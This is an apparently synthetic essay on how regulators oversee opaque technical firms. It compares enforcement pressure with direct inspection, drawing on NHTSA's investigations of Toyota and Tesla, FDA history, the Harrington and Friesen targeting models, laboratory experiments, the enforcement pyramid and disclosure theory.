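# Enforcement Leverage and Direct Verification in the Oversight of Opaque Technical Firms

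## What regulators can check and what they can threaten

Government agencies that oversee technical industries can find out whether a firm is following the rules in two broad ways. They can test or inspect the product themselves, or they can press the firm to explain itself, correct problems or disclose information, using deadlines, warnings, withheld approvals and possible penalties. Most agencies do some of each. They rely mainly on pressure when the firm understands its product far better than officials do, which is common with aircraft, reactors and car software and is now normal with large AI models. How far pressure can replace checking depends a good deal on what officials could have checked themselves.

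A factory's waste pipe is easy to check. In the United States, a plant that discharges into a river needs a permit that sets enforceable limits on what may leave the pipe. Under the federal Environmental Protection Agency's *NPDES Compliance Inspection Manual* (2017), an inspector goes to the sampling point in the permit, fills a container over no more than fifteen minutes (or collects portions over a longer period), labels it and sends it to a laboratory. Regulators can then compare the laboratory's measurement with the limit. According to West Virginia DEP's *NPDES Inspection and Enforcement Procedure* (2018), the state's inspectors take these samples once a calendar year for every permit, at every outlet with a discharge and for every limit.

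In 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, was investigating drivers' reports that their Toyotas accelerated on their own, which many blamed on the electronics. NHTSA had two electrical engineers on staff (Congressional Research Service, 2010), so it borrowed engineers from NASA. David Strickland, who ran NHTSA at the time, told E&E News that the space agency's experience with software and failure analysis "was the very capacity we needed". The NASA team reviewed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code, and in February 2011 the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that there was no electronic cause. An expert witness for people suing Toyota later examined the code of the 2005 Camry and concluded that it contained bugs that could cause unintended acceleration. The software was much harder to judge than a factory's water discharge.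 A factory can dispute where an inspector took a sample, but its permit sets a limit that both sides can refer to, and there was no comparable limit for the throttle software.

Direct verification is testing or inspecting the thing a firm makes a claim about, without relying on the firm's word, for example by sampling a discharge pipe. Enforcement leverage is pressure that makes a firm comply or disclose because refusing would leave it worse off. Even a mild letter is leverage if the firm has something to lose by ignoring it. The letter's force comes from a credible threat, meaning one that the firm believes the overseer is able and willing to carry out. Information asymmetry is the gap between what the firm knows and what the overseer knows. An opaque firm is one whose product or conduct outsiders cannot assess without its help.

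Even the pipe inspector relies partly on the firm. Permit holders must sample their own discharges and report the results, which is why the legal handbook *EPA enforcement* calls detecting violations "relatively simple" for the agency. EPA lists verifying the accuracy of those reports as one purpose of an inspection. A single sample a year would reveal little about the other 364 days. It is more useful as a check on the firm's reports, because a plant that files false figures risks having a sample contradict them.

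### What the firm withholds and what nobody knows

The term "information asymmetry" implies that the firm has the answer and the regulator lacks it, which is often true. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, point out that manufacturers learn about hazards from their own tests and from customer and worker complaints, and that tobacco and chemical companies knew about the dangers of cigarettes and vinyl chloride decades before the government did. They also describe how David Kessler, then commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asked agency chemists to establish whether cigarette makers were adding nicotine. The laboratory tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, then spent weeks looking for mica particles that might have been a source of added nicotine. This work did not help, and Kessler got much better information from inside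 the industry.

In cases like this, someone at the firm is withholding information, as at Volkswagen, where engineers knew about the software that disguised the emissions of diesel cars. Because someone has the answer, pressure can draw it out, but not reliably. Coglianese and colleagues note that an American agency can compel only the disclosures that Congress has authorised (the FDA had no general subpoena power against the tobacco companies) and must know what to ask for. They also note that a firm that hands over exactly the document requested rarely adds anything else. Hostile questioning tends to narrow the answers further.

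Sometimes the firm does not have the information either. Firms may prefer not to know, and Coglianese and colleagues remark that "ignorance is a virtue" when knowledge would bring pressure for costly changes. Ignorance can also come from disorder. In March 2026 NHTSA stepped up an investigation into how Tesla's driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving, copes with sun glare, fog and dust. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying the relevant crashes uniformly, and the investigators thought this could have led to under-reporting. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports this but does not present it as an accusation of concealment. A penalty for hiding crashes does little about crashes that the company has not identified in its own records, so pressure is useful here only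 if it makes the firm look for them.

*Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that NHTSA was investigating 62 complaints that Teslas had broken traffic laws while driving themselves, for example by running red lights. The agency sent Tesla a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers with a deadline and penalties for false replies. Tesla searched its records by keyword, got many items unrelated to traffic violations, and asked for five more weeks to go through the remaining 8,313 by hand. Its staff could review about 300 a day, according to *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* (Asianet Newsable, 2026), so the work would take roughly 28 days. Apparently nobody had sorted these records before NHTSA asked. Tesla is still the one sorting them, though, so NHTSA can rely on the count only if it samples the records itself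 or has some reason to think Tesla would fear being caught in a miscount.

### Changing what a firm does and making it talk

Agencies use leverage to change a firm's conduct and to get information from the firm. They need different abilities for each.

To change a firm's conduct, an agency needs some way to see whether the conduct has changed. This is fairly easy with shops that sell tobacco to minors. The FDA made 164,696 surprise inspections of tobacco retailers in 2016, according to the agency's database as cited in *Regulatory Monitors* (Van Loo, 2019), so a retailer who promises to stop can expect an inspector to check. If an opaque firm promises to change its software, the agency may never learn whether it did.

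NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, shows how a regulator can use the threat of penalties to obtain information. The United States does not approve car designs in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. The agency opened the inquiry on September 3, 2026, the day Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. Its notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026), defined the subject as the process and technical data Tesla relied on to certify the car. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reported that a week later the agency issued a Special Order with 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath by September 30. Tesla faced penalties of up to $139 million if it failed to answer fully and truthfully.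 Federal law forbids a manufacturer to certify a vehicle if, with reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. NHTSA could therefore begin by examining what Tesla knew and how it had reasoned, without first testing the car.

The $139 million comes to about $85 for each of the 1.64 million vehicles Tesla delivered in 2025, and the oath may well matter more to its lawyers than the money. For opaque firms, the more important question is which failures the threat works against. NHTSA needs no software engineers to notice a missed deadline, and it can treat silence or an evasive reply as a sign that the truth is unfavourable, which lawyers call an adverse inference. But to punish a false answer that is complete, punctual and sworn, the agency has to find out that it is false.

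Threats aimed at the product itself face the same difficulty at an earlier stage. To establish a safety defect, NHTSA must show that a defect exists and that it is related to safety, as the National Academies explained in a report on car electronics. A manufacturer that doubts the agency can prove both has less reason to give way.

A firm can also make its violations harder to detect. In *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, Heyes (1994) models polluters that can spend money to lower the detection probability, which is the chance that an inspection of a violating firm reveals the violation. A firm might build spotless areas for inspectors to see, buy land so that remote sensors have to sit further away, or choose production technology that is hard to inspect. The fine it expects to pay is the product of its chance of violating, the chance of an inspection, the detection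 probability and the size of the fine. Raising the fine gives the firm more reason both to avoid violations and to hide them, and under some conditions the second effect is larger and the firm takes less care than before. More thorough inspections do not have this perverse effect in the model. Although this is only a model of polluters, it gives a reason to doubt that a heavier penalty can always make up for weak checking.

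### The tools, from a question to a closure

Van Loo surveyed all nineteen federal business regulators with more than 1,000 employees, a group that does not include NHTSA. The survey drew on staff manuals, annual reports, budget requests and job postings, and on at least one interview at each agency. It covered "regulatory monitors", the inspectors and examiners whose core power is to regularly obtain non-public information from businesses without suspecting wrongdoing. At eleven of the nineteen agencies, monitors make up more than 85 percent of the combined monitoring and legal staff. They drive the milder forms of enforcement at fifteen agencies, and can stop a firm from doing business at eleven or more.

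A regulator's mildest tool is a question, such as the NHTSA inquiry that preceded the Special Order. A recommendation is the next step up. It is not binding, but energy companies carried out 98 percent of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's audit recommendations within six months in fiscal year 2016, by the commission's own figures. A warning adds an explicit prospect of something worse. The FDA describes its warning letters as "informal and advisory" and as a chance to correct a problem before it takes action. In fiscal year 2016 its inspections group sent 14,590 of them, while its legal division brought 21 injunctions and seizures, or about 700 letters for every case. Escalation is the step-by-step move from advice to warning to formal notice to sanction. Scholars often draw it as an enforcement pyramid, with the gentle tools at the wide base.

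A formal notice legally obliges a firm to respond. The Special Order to Tesla did this, and Lambert distinguishes it, as a legal demand, from the earlier inquiry, which was a request. Publicity pressures a firm by influencing its customers and investors. In January 2017, inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) found a serious violation at an Amazon warehouse. The fine was $5,975, a trivial amount for Amazon, but the agency also posted the finding online under the company's name. Van Loo thinks companies fear this publicity more than small fines.

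An agency that must approve a product before sale can block it by withholding approval. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, about a month into her job at the FDA, received an application for a new sleeping aid that doctors in other countries were also prescribing for morning sickness. She kept asking for better clinical evidence than the FDA usually required, while the manufacturer contacted the agency more than forty-six times to speed up approval. The drug was thalidomide, which killed or maimed an estimated 10,000 babies in Germany alone. Kelsey did not know it would do this, and her requests did not uncover the harm, because the manufacturer never produced the evidence she wanted. But the firm could not sell the drug without approval, and it eventually withdrew the application. Of a regulator's tools, this one works best when knowledge is missing, because the firm loses sales for as long as the agency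 lacks the evidence it needs. Regulators whose firms certify their own products, such as NHTSA, do not have this power.

Fines and closures rank as the most severe sanctions. Offshore oil inspectors build the case for a civil penalty after a death or explosion, and such penalties totaled more than $6 million in 2015. The inspectors can also halt work immediately, and they shut down certain Exxon operations thirteen times in 2014. The ranking is rough, because a withheld approval can cost a drug company far more than most fines, and a day's closure can cost a firm less than bad publicity.

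Agencies can apply extra scrutiny at any stage, so it has no fixed place on this scale. Van Loo, borrowing a phrase from a study of criminal courts, says that the process is the punishment. Inspections and document requests take up staff time even when they find nothing, and an inspector can order more of them. OSHA says openly that it inspects severe violators more often and rewards good employers with fewer visits. Lawyers warn food companies that ignoring an FDA inspector's request is likely to bring "extraordinarily intense and more frequent inspections". Most agencies avoid calling extra scrutiny a punishment, since the Supreme Court has required business searches to follow a general administrative plan and an admission might invite a lawsuit. Economists have modelled a formal version, targeted scrutiny, in which violators move to a group that faces more inspections and heavier fines.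 When Tesla asked NHTSA for more time, it said that answering three large information requests in short succession was "unduly burdensome" and affected the quality of its responses. An overseer who wants good answers has reason to take the claim about quality seriously.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Van Loo's figures show which tools agencies have and how often they use some of them, but they cannot show whether the tools work. As Van Loo concedes, an agency may impose fewer sanctions because it has grown lax or because firms are behaving better, and the count would be the same either way.

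Economic models can show what follows if firms weigh the expense of complying against the consequences of getting caught, and laboratory experiments can show whether people behave that way when the stakes are small and the rules are clear. Field experiments, in which an agency sends letters or inspectors to randomly chosen firms, give the best evidence of cause and effect. But researchers can run them only where they can measure compliance, so they are weakest for the firms that nobody can check. Enforcement records cover many more firms over longer periods, but they include only violations that someone found or the firm reported. Fieldwork with inspectors reveals bargaining and bluffing that official records leave out, though it usually covers only a few offices at a time. Case histories of deception can show how long pressure failed and what finally exposed the deception, but they are biased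 because they cover only deceptions that someone uncovered.

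## Models of inspection and penalty, and their laboratory tests

The economics of enforcement starts from a comparison that Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968. A firm weighs the cost of following a rule against the fine for breaking it, multiplied by the chance of having to pay. If c is the cost of complying for one period, p the chance of an inspection and F the fine, the firm complies when

c ≤ p × F

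An agency that inspects a tenth of firms each month and fines violators $1,000 would therefore get compliance only from firms that can comply for $100 a month or less. The rule is static, so nothing a firm did last month affects how the agency treats it this month. It also assumes that managers care only about money, that they know the inspection rate and the fine, and that an inspection always reveals a violation.

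On this reasoning an agency could save money by inspecting rarely and fining heavily, but in practice something usually limits the fine. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000) surveys the reasons. Most American states cap penalties by statute, and a huge fine imposed on one violator in a thousand can look arbitrary. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns, and some corporations put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which further reduces what an agency can collect.

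The static rule then predicts a good deal of lawbreaking. In an average year in the period the economist Winston Harrington examined, Connecticut officials issued notices for about 800 pollution violations and imposed penalties averaging $221 in 21 cases, or less than $6 for each violation they knew about. Yet firms seemed to comply most of the time, a puzzle economists now call the Harrington paradox.

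The way agencies count compliance may explain some of the paradox. They usually list a plant as compliant unless they have shown otherwise, and in 1979 the General Accounting Office estimated that only 3 percent of the plants listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. An early White House study estimated that 65 percent of industrial sources violated the rules, but only 11 percent of the time. So even the violators complied most of the time, which still needs explaining when the penalties are so small. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that researchers outside economics have looked to social norms and to corporate cultures that encourage compliance. Harrington still assumed that firms care only about money but dropped the assumption that their past does not matter.

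### Harrington's two groups

In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), Harrington models targeted scrutiny, a form of enforcement leverage, with an agency that sorts firms into two groups. Firms in good standing face few inspections and small fines or none. Targeted firms face more inspections and the largest fine the law allows. The agency moves a firm in good standing to the targeted group when inspectors find a violation, and may return a targeted firm to good standing when they find it complying.

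In an illustrative example, complying costs the firm 100 per period. The agency inspects firms in good standing with probability 0.1 and does not fine them. It inspects targeted firms with probability 0.5 and fines violators 150. One clean inspection returns a targeted firm to good standing. The firm's discount factor is 0.9, so it counts a cost next period at 90 percent of the same cost today.

The static rule predicts no compliance anywhere. A violation costs nothing in good standing, and the expected fine for a targeted firm is 0.5 × 150 = 75, which is less than 100. But suppose the firm violates while in good standing and complies when targeted. Let G be the total discounted cost it expects from now on if it is in good standing, and T the same total if it is targeted. In good standing it pays nothing now and has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a target. As a target it pays 100 and has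 an even chance of getting out. So

G = 0.9 × (0.9G + 0.1T)

T = 100 + 0.9 × (0.5G + 0.5T)

which gives G ≈ 141 and T ≈ 297. Being a target is worse by about 156.

A targeted firm that violates for one period saves 25, the difference between the 100 it costs to comply and the expected fine of 75. But it gives up an even chance of returning to good standing next period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 156, or about 70, so complying is better by about 45. A firm in good standing does better by violating, because complying would cost it 100 and violating carries only a one-in-ten chance of becoming a target, an expected loss of about 14.

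The firm therefore cycles through ten periods in good standing, on average, and then two as a target. It complies one-sixth of the time and never pays a fine. The agency's average inspection rate is also one-sixth. If the agency spread the same number of inspections evenly over all firms, the expected fine would be 25 and nobody would comply.

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, works out the general cut-offs. Write p₁ and F₁ for the inspection rate and fine in good standing, p₂ and F₂ for those in the targeted group, u for the chance that a clean inspection returns a targeted firm, and β for the discount factor. A firm with costs of p₁F₁ or less always complies. A firm with higher costs complies only when targeted, as long as its cost is no more than

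p₂F₂ + βp₂u(p₂F₂ − p₁F₁) / (1 − β + βp₁)

The first term is the expected fine, which is the cut-off under the static rule. The rest is the value of leaving the targeted group. In the example, the cut-off is 75 + 33.75/0.19, or about 253, which is more than three times the expected fine. Firms with compliance costs above the cut-off always violate.

Inspecting all firms equally often is a weak baseline for this comparison, however. The agency could instead pick one-sixth of the firms and inspect them two-thirds of the time, permanently. Their expected fine would be 100, just enough to make them comply, and the agency would use fewer inspections than in the example. Harrington's scheme does better than this only after the agency has tuned it. Friesen improves on Harrington's scheme by moving firms into the targeted group at random and never inspecting the others. A targeted firm complies because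 of the time it can expect to spend outside the group after release, and the agency can set that expected time by lottery. The calculation below uses the same firm and the same maximum fine of 150.

| Scheme | Average inspection rate | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate for every firm | 0.167 | None |
| Two groups, with the example's numbers | 0.167 | One-sixth |
| A fixed sixth of firms, inspected at 0.667 | 0.111 | One-sixth |
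| Harrington's two groups, tuned (rates 0.027 and 0.338, 40 percent chance of return) | 0.079 | One-sixth |
| Friesen's random targeting (rates 0 and 0.258) | 0.043 | One-sixth |

None of the two-group schemes helps an agency that wants full compliance. As Friesen points out, a firm that always complies loses nothing by being in the targeted group, so the expected fine in good standing has to exceed the cost of complying, as in the static rule. The savings come from tolerating violations most of the time. That may suit an agency dealing with many small breaches, but Friesen expects a regulator to want compliance close to 100 percent for toxic substances, where the savings mostly disappear.

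### Costs the agency does not know

Harrington's model assumes that all firms are alike and that the agency knows their compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, argues that the results depend heavily on both assumptions and may not hold when the agency lacks this information. The worked example shows one way they can fail when costs differ. Since there is no fine in good standing, even a firm that could comply for 5 violates until inspectors catch it, so it complies only one-sixth of the time. If the agency instead inspected every firm at a rate of one-sixth and fined every violation 150, each firm with costs of 25 or less would comply all the time. When more than one firm in six has costs that low, random inspection produces more compliance from the same effort. An agency therefore needs to know roughly how costs vary across firms before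 it can choose between the two schemes, and when a firm is opaque, that information comes mainly from the firm itself.

There is also a fairness problem. In a 1991 paper that Friesen cites, Jon Harford and Harrington concede that two firms with identical costs will end up polluting different amounts, depending on which group each is in. Society therefore pays more than necessary for the same reduction in pollution. Garvie and Keeler (1994) find that an agency with limited powers and money will usually concentrate on the firms for which compliance is most expensive, so those firms face higher penalties than firms with lower costs.

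Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing: revisiting the Harrington paradox*, explain the paradox without reference to a firm's past. An agency usually deals with one firm in several places or under several rules, and it can overlook violations in one in return for compliance in another. Suppose complying costs a firm 15 at each of two plants and the largest possible fine is 10 per plant. If the agency detects and fines every violation, the firm pays 20 in fines and complies at neither plant. If the agency offers to ignore one plant as long as the other complies, the firm accepts, because complying at one plant costs it only 15. Compliance rises from zero to half although the agency collects no fines, so an outsider would see no reason for the firm to comply.

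The same offer reduces compliance when compliance costs are low. A firm that could comply for 8 at each plant would have done so at both, but the deal lets it off at one. Since the agency cannot see each firm's costs, whether it gains from dealing depends on how many firms of each type there are. If costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the gain is largest when the biggest possible fine is a quarter of that maximum, and disappears by the time the fine reaches half. Heyes's survey adds that lawsuits by private citizens could reduce compliance both here and in Harrington's model, because both depend on the agency being able to let a known violator off.

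Regulatory dealing requires less checking than full enforcement, but the agency still has to verify that the firm complies at the plant where it promised to. A firm that can choose which promise to make will prefer one that officials cannot check.

### What people do in the laboratory

Researchers have found it hard to test these models on real firms because they can't see what uninspected firms are doing, but in a laboratory they can see every choice. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had 114 undergraduates at Purdue University act as firms in Harrington's scheme. Each student made 61 decisions to comply or violate, over seven sequences of periods, and typically earned about $13. Each sequence had a 90 percent chance of continuing after every period, which gives people the same reason to care about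 the future as a discount factor of 0.9.

Students in good standing faced a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars. Targeted students faced a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300. The cost of complying was 100, 200 or 375, and a clean inspection returned a targeted student to good standing either 10 or 90 percent of the time. One extra sequence set the cost at 7, so that complying was always the best choice. The table shows how often targeted students violated, with the model's prediction in brackets.

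| Cost of complying | 10 percent chance of return | 90 percent chance of return |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | not run | 15% (0%) |
| 100 | 22% (0%) | 18% (0%) |
| 200 | 49% (100%) | 37% (0%) |
| 375 | 81% (100%) | 64% (100%) |

The row for a cost of 200 is the important one. The expected fine is 150, so the static rule predicts that everyone violates. The model predicts that everyone complies when the chance of return is good and that no one does when it is poor. In the experiment, 63 percent of choices were to comply when the chance was good, and 51 percent were when it was poor. The prospect of getting out did change behavior, but by 12 percentage points rather than the predicted 100. It also reduced violations at a cost of 375, where the model predicts that students violate whatever their chance of return.

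The model predicts that students in good standing will always violate, except at a cost of 7, but they violated between 73 and 93 percent of the time. Cason and Gangadharan found no students who always cheated or were always honest. Every student violated at least a third of the time and complied at least 15 percent.

Their explanation is that people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes cost more. They fitted a model in which each strategy's probability rises smoothly with its payoff, with one parameter for how noisy the choices are. With a cost of 100 and a 10 percent chance of return, for example, a targeted student could expect 3,125 from complying only when targeted, 3,000 from always complying and 2,500 from always violating. The fitted model puts the probability of always violating at 22 percent, which matches the observed violation rate. Its largest error in any treatment was 14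 percentage points. Choices became less noisy as students gained experience. Adding risk aversion, the other obvious explanation, did not improve the fit.

This matters for anyone who wants to use the tuned schemes in the table of inspection rates. Tuning saves inspections by leaving the firm almost indifferent between complying and violating. People in that position choose more or less at random, and Cason and Gangadharan calculate that a firm at Harrington's optimum would comply only about half the time when targeted. The untuned example requires twice as many inspections but makes complying clearly better for the firm, so it seems the better choice if managers are as erratic as students.

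Cason and Gangadharan compare their results with an earlier experiment, *The Good, the Bad and the Regulator* (2004) by Jeremy Clark, Lana Friesen and Andrew Muller, which tested Harrington's scheme and Friesen's random targeting against simple random audits. It labeled the choices "Option A" and "Option B" so that nobody would comply just because "violate" sounded bad. Under Harrington's scheme, people complied 12 percent of the time in good standing and 75 percent when targeted, compared with 11 and 63 percent in Cason and Gangadharan's most similar treatment, so the wording seems to have made little difference. Friesen's scheme needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection.

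An older tax experiment, by James Alm and colleagues in 1993, found a weakness in rules that respond to cheating only with future audits. If a bad audit guarantees audits in the next two periods, people cheat until they are caught, report honestly for two periods and then go back to cheating. Auditing past years after a bad result worked better, because people could not escape scrutiny of their earlier returns. An agency can copy this only where past conduct leaves records it can check, which is rarely true of smoke or waste water.

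*Regulatory Dealing* (Coria and Villegas-Palacio, 2014) tested a bargain of the kind Heyes and Rickman describe in the laboratory. The regulator monitors a firm less often if it adopts a cleaner technology. In both the model and the experiment, the bargain could produce the lowest total emissions even when adopters violated more often, because more firms adopted the technology. The regulator must be able to see which technology a firm is using.

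### Inspections that miss violations

In Harrington's model and in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, an inspection always reveals whether a firm is complying. This assumption is the main concern when the firm is opaque. In the worked example, let d be the probability that an inspection detects a violation, and suppose the agency treats a firm as clean when inspectors miss its violation. A violating firm in good standing then stays there if the violation is missed, and one in the targeted group is released from it.

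The expected fine for a targeted firm falls from 75 to 75d. The reward for complying shrinks as well, because violators can now get out too. A complying firm leaves the targeted group with probability 0.5 and a violating firm with probability 0.5 × (1 − d), so complying improves the odds by only 0.5d. And getting out is worth less than before, since what the firm escapes is a smaller expected fine. The two reductions multiply, and the highest cost at which a targeted firm complies becomes

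75d + 33.75d² / (0.55 − 0.36d)

With perfect detection this is 253, as before. It falls to 142 when d is 0.8, to 108 when d is 0.7 and to 81 when d is 0.6. The firm's cost is 100, so compliance in the targeted group stops when d drops below about 0.67. Above that point the firm complies between 12 and 17 percent of the time, and below it the firm never complies. Choices in the laboratory were noisy, which suggests that real firms would stop complying more gradually.

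Friesen remarks that the results on targeting survive imperfect inspections as long as inspections have some power to tell violators from compliers. This is true of the direction of the effect. When d is 0.6, targeted scrutiny still raises the cut-off from 45, the level the expected fine alone would achieve, to 81, but a firm whose cost is 100 would still not comply. Leverage multiplies the effect of detection but cannot replace it, so when d is zero the cut-off is zero however large the fine.

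A bigger fine can make up for weak detection. To keep the firm complying, the agency would need a fine of about 249 with d at 0.5, and about 1,840 with d at 0.1, which is more than twelve times the original. If the law caps fines, the agency soon reaches the cap.

An agency would also have trouble spotting this failure in its own figures. The example firm pays no fines under perfect detection, but when d is 0.6 it violates all the time and pays about 10 per period on average. A scheme that had stopped working would therefore show more penalties than one that worked.

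An agency can sustain compliance with a lower detection probability if it releases a targeted firm only when the firm has shown that it complies, and keeps it in the targeted group when an inspection is inconclusive. If a complying firm can always supply that proof and a violating firm cannot fake it, the detection probability below which firms stop complying falls from 0.67 to about 0.29. This rule moves part of the work of checking onto the firm, much as Frances Kelsey did by refusing to approve thalidomide without better evidence, but the agency must still be able to recognize good evidence.

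So far d has been a fact about the inspectors. In his 1994 model of firms that make themselves harder to inspect, Heyes lets the firm choose it in part. The firm spends e on taking care and n on concealment, and tries to keep down the total

e + ωn + π(e) × μ × p(t, n) × f

where ω is the price of concealment, π(e) the chance of a violation given the care taken, μ the frequency of inspections, p(t, n) the detection probability given their thoroughness t and the concealment n, and f the fine. Frequency and fine enter only as a product, so more frequent inspections can backfire in the same way as heavier fines. More thorough inspections do not, because Heyes assumes that concealment buys less when inspectors look harder. The advice that follows is to inspect less often and more thoroughly than the standard models suggest.

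In the worked example, a firm in good standing that could lower the detection probability from 1 to 0.6 would never comply again and would save about 68 in total. For that concealment it would pay up to the amount saved, which is less than the cost of complying for a single period.

Heyes also separates quick responses from slow ones. A firm can take more care tomorrow, but how easy it is to inspect often depends on equipment that it replaces only every few years. After a crackdown, care may jump and then slip back as the firm installs equipment that is harder to inspect, and an evaluation that stopped after a year would miss the decline. Heyes offers this as an explanation for reforms that seem to wear off, which others had attributed to industry capturing the regulator.

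*Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* models firms that can invest in avoiding detection, and finds that the best fine is the largest possible when inspections are a surprise but may be lower when the agency announces them. After an inspection, the firm can still fight the finding. William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, complained that four out of five of his decisions ended up in court. Heyes's survey describes a 1989 model by John Kambhu in which firms already in violation respond to a tighter standard by spending more on lawyers and cleaning up less.

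### Escalating by steps

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, based a general theory on the idea that punishment should depend on what a firm does. Their enforcement pyramid, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), runs from persuasion through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and suspension of a license to permanent loss of the license. An agency moves up a step when a firm fails to respond and back down when it does.

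The argument assumes that managers obey the law for different reasons. Some obey because they think they should, and an agency that opens with a fine insults them and teaches them to resist. Others obey only when it is in their interest, and they will take advantage of an agency that only ever persuades. Officials cannot tell the two apart in advance. Starting gently and escalating suits both, because the firm's response shows which approach it needs. The severe sanctions at the top mostly work as threats, since they give firms a reason to settle at the bottom. An agency with just one drastic sanction has less leverage than it appears to, because nobody believes that it would, for example, close a factory over a late form.

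The pyramid is based on a repeated game. *Cooperation, Deterrence and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* models when agencies and firms can maintain stable cooperation even though firms are always tempted to evade in the short run. In such a game, each side cooperates as long as the other did so in the previous round. The firm gives up the gain from evading today to keep easier treatment tomorrow. The targeted firm in Harrington's model makes the same calculation, but the pyramid also includes managers with a sense of duty, whom Harrington leaves out.

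Robert Baldwin and Julia Black's *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) collects the main criticisms of the pyramid. Escalating step by step is the wrong approach when a single failure could be catastrophic, because the agency may need to go straight to the top. Coming back down is difficult once penalties have soured the relationship. A firm's conduct may also depend more on its competitors or its own culture than on anything the regulator does, in which case an agency that escalates is misreading that conduct as a response to its own actions. Both the pyramid and Harrington's scheme treat repeat offenders more harshly, but Shimshack and Ward (2018) write that it is not clear that a regulator with limited resources, trying to minimize violations, should punish one more violation by a frequent offender more severely than one by an occasional offender.

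The most serious problem with applying the theory to an opaque firm is that the agency has to see how the firm responds. If a firm says it has fixed its software and the agency cannot tell whether it has, the agency will move back down the pyramid just as it would after a real repair. This is the same problem as the missed violation in the worked example, with a warning letter in place of an inspection. The theory holds up better when the agency is demanding documents by a deadline.

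### Reading silence as bad news

A separate line of theory concerns when a firm will tell the truth without any inspection. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of the argument in 1981. In it, a firm knows the quality of its product and can prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie. For example, five firms have safety scores from 1 to 5, and their overseer knows only that range. If all of them stay silent, the overseer assumes each has the average score, 3. The firms with scores of 4 and 5 do better by publishing their scores, so they do. The average of the silent firms is now 2, so the firm with a score of 3 publishes too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the firm with a score of 2 also publishes. Only the firm with a score of 1 stays silent, and the overseer can infer its score from its silence.

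This is the reasoning behind an adverse inference. It appeals to overseers of opaque firms because they don't have to test anything, though they still need some way to act on a bad inference, such as withholding an approval. It also depends on the strong assumptions that disclosure itself places no burden on the firm and that the overseer knows the firm has the information.

That last condition fails easily. Suppose the five scores stay the same, but there is an even chance that a firm has never measured its own. Silence may now mean ignorance, so the overseer judges it less harshly. The silent firms are those that do not know their scores, which average 3, and those that know they scored 1 or 2. Together they average about 2.6, so firms with scores of 1 or 2 look better by staying silent, while informed firms with scores of 3 or more still disclose. A firm with disordered records, as Tesla's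 crash data seem to have been, can produce the same effect without hiding anything, and this gives other firms a reason to let their own records become disordered. An overseer can respond by requiring firms to measure and no longer accepting ignorance as an answer.

The argument assumes a ban on lying, and enforcing that ban requires direct verification. If firms can make up their scores, the worst firm reports a 5 and disclosure carries no information. Deterring false reports may not take much checking, because inspectors can test a specific published claim more easily than they can search an entire product for unknown faults.

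Heavy penalties for the underlying problem can also discourage firms from reporting it. Heyes's survey describes a 1999 model by John Livernois and Chris McKenna in which a firm's pollution equipment sometimes stops working, and the firm must report the breakdown and repair it. If the fine for the breakdown is too high, firms stop reporting, and more of the equipment stays broken. In the model, the regulator gets more compliance by lowering the fine for the breakdown and raising the fine for not reporting it.

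Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the disclosure argument in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player knew a number and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. Players with good numbers revealed them. Players with poor numbers often kept quiet, which benefited them because the guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. Guessers improved when they were repeatedly told the hidden number after guessing. An overseer of an opaque firm seldom gets that feedback, because what the firm withholds usually stays hidden.

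## Field experiments and enforcement records

Enforcement records leave out the violations that nobody found or reported, which makes trends in them hard to read. If an agency oversees N firms, its inspectors will record roughly

N × v × i × d

violations in a year, where v is the share of firms breaking the rule, i the share that the agency inspects and d the detection probability. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, of which 30 percent are in violation. The agency inspects 200 at random and its inspectors notice half of the violations in front of them, so 30 go on file. The next year only 15 do. Perhaps half the violators have reformed. Or perhaps none have, and firms have become so good at hiding violations that inspectors now notice only a quarter of them. The files look the same either way.

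The count of violations can also rise because inspectors get better at finding them. Since 2017 E&E Lab, a research group, has worked at the EPA's headquarters on a statistical model that uses nearly two decades of records to predict which facilities are breaking the hazardous waste rules. The group reports that inspectors detected 82 percent more violations at no extra cost. Someone who saw only the totals could easily mistake that increase for a sharp drop in compliance.

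To avoid this problem, researchers need a measure of what firms did that does not depend on the agency catching them. Some enforcement studies come much closer to having one than others.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

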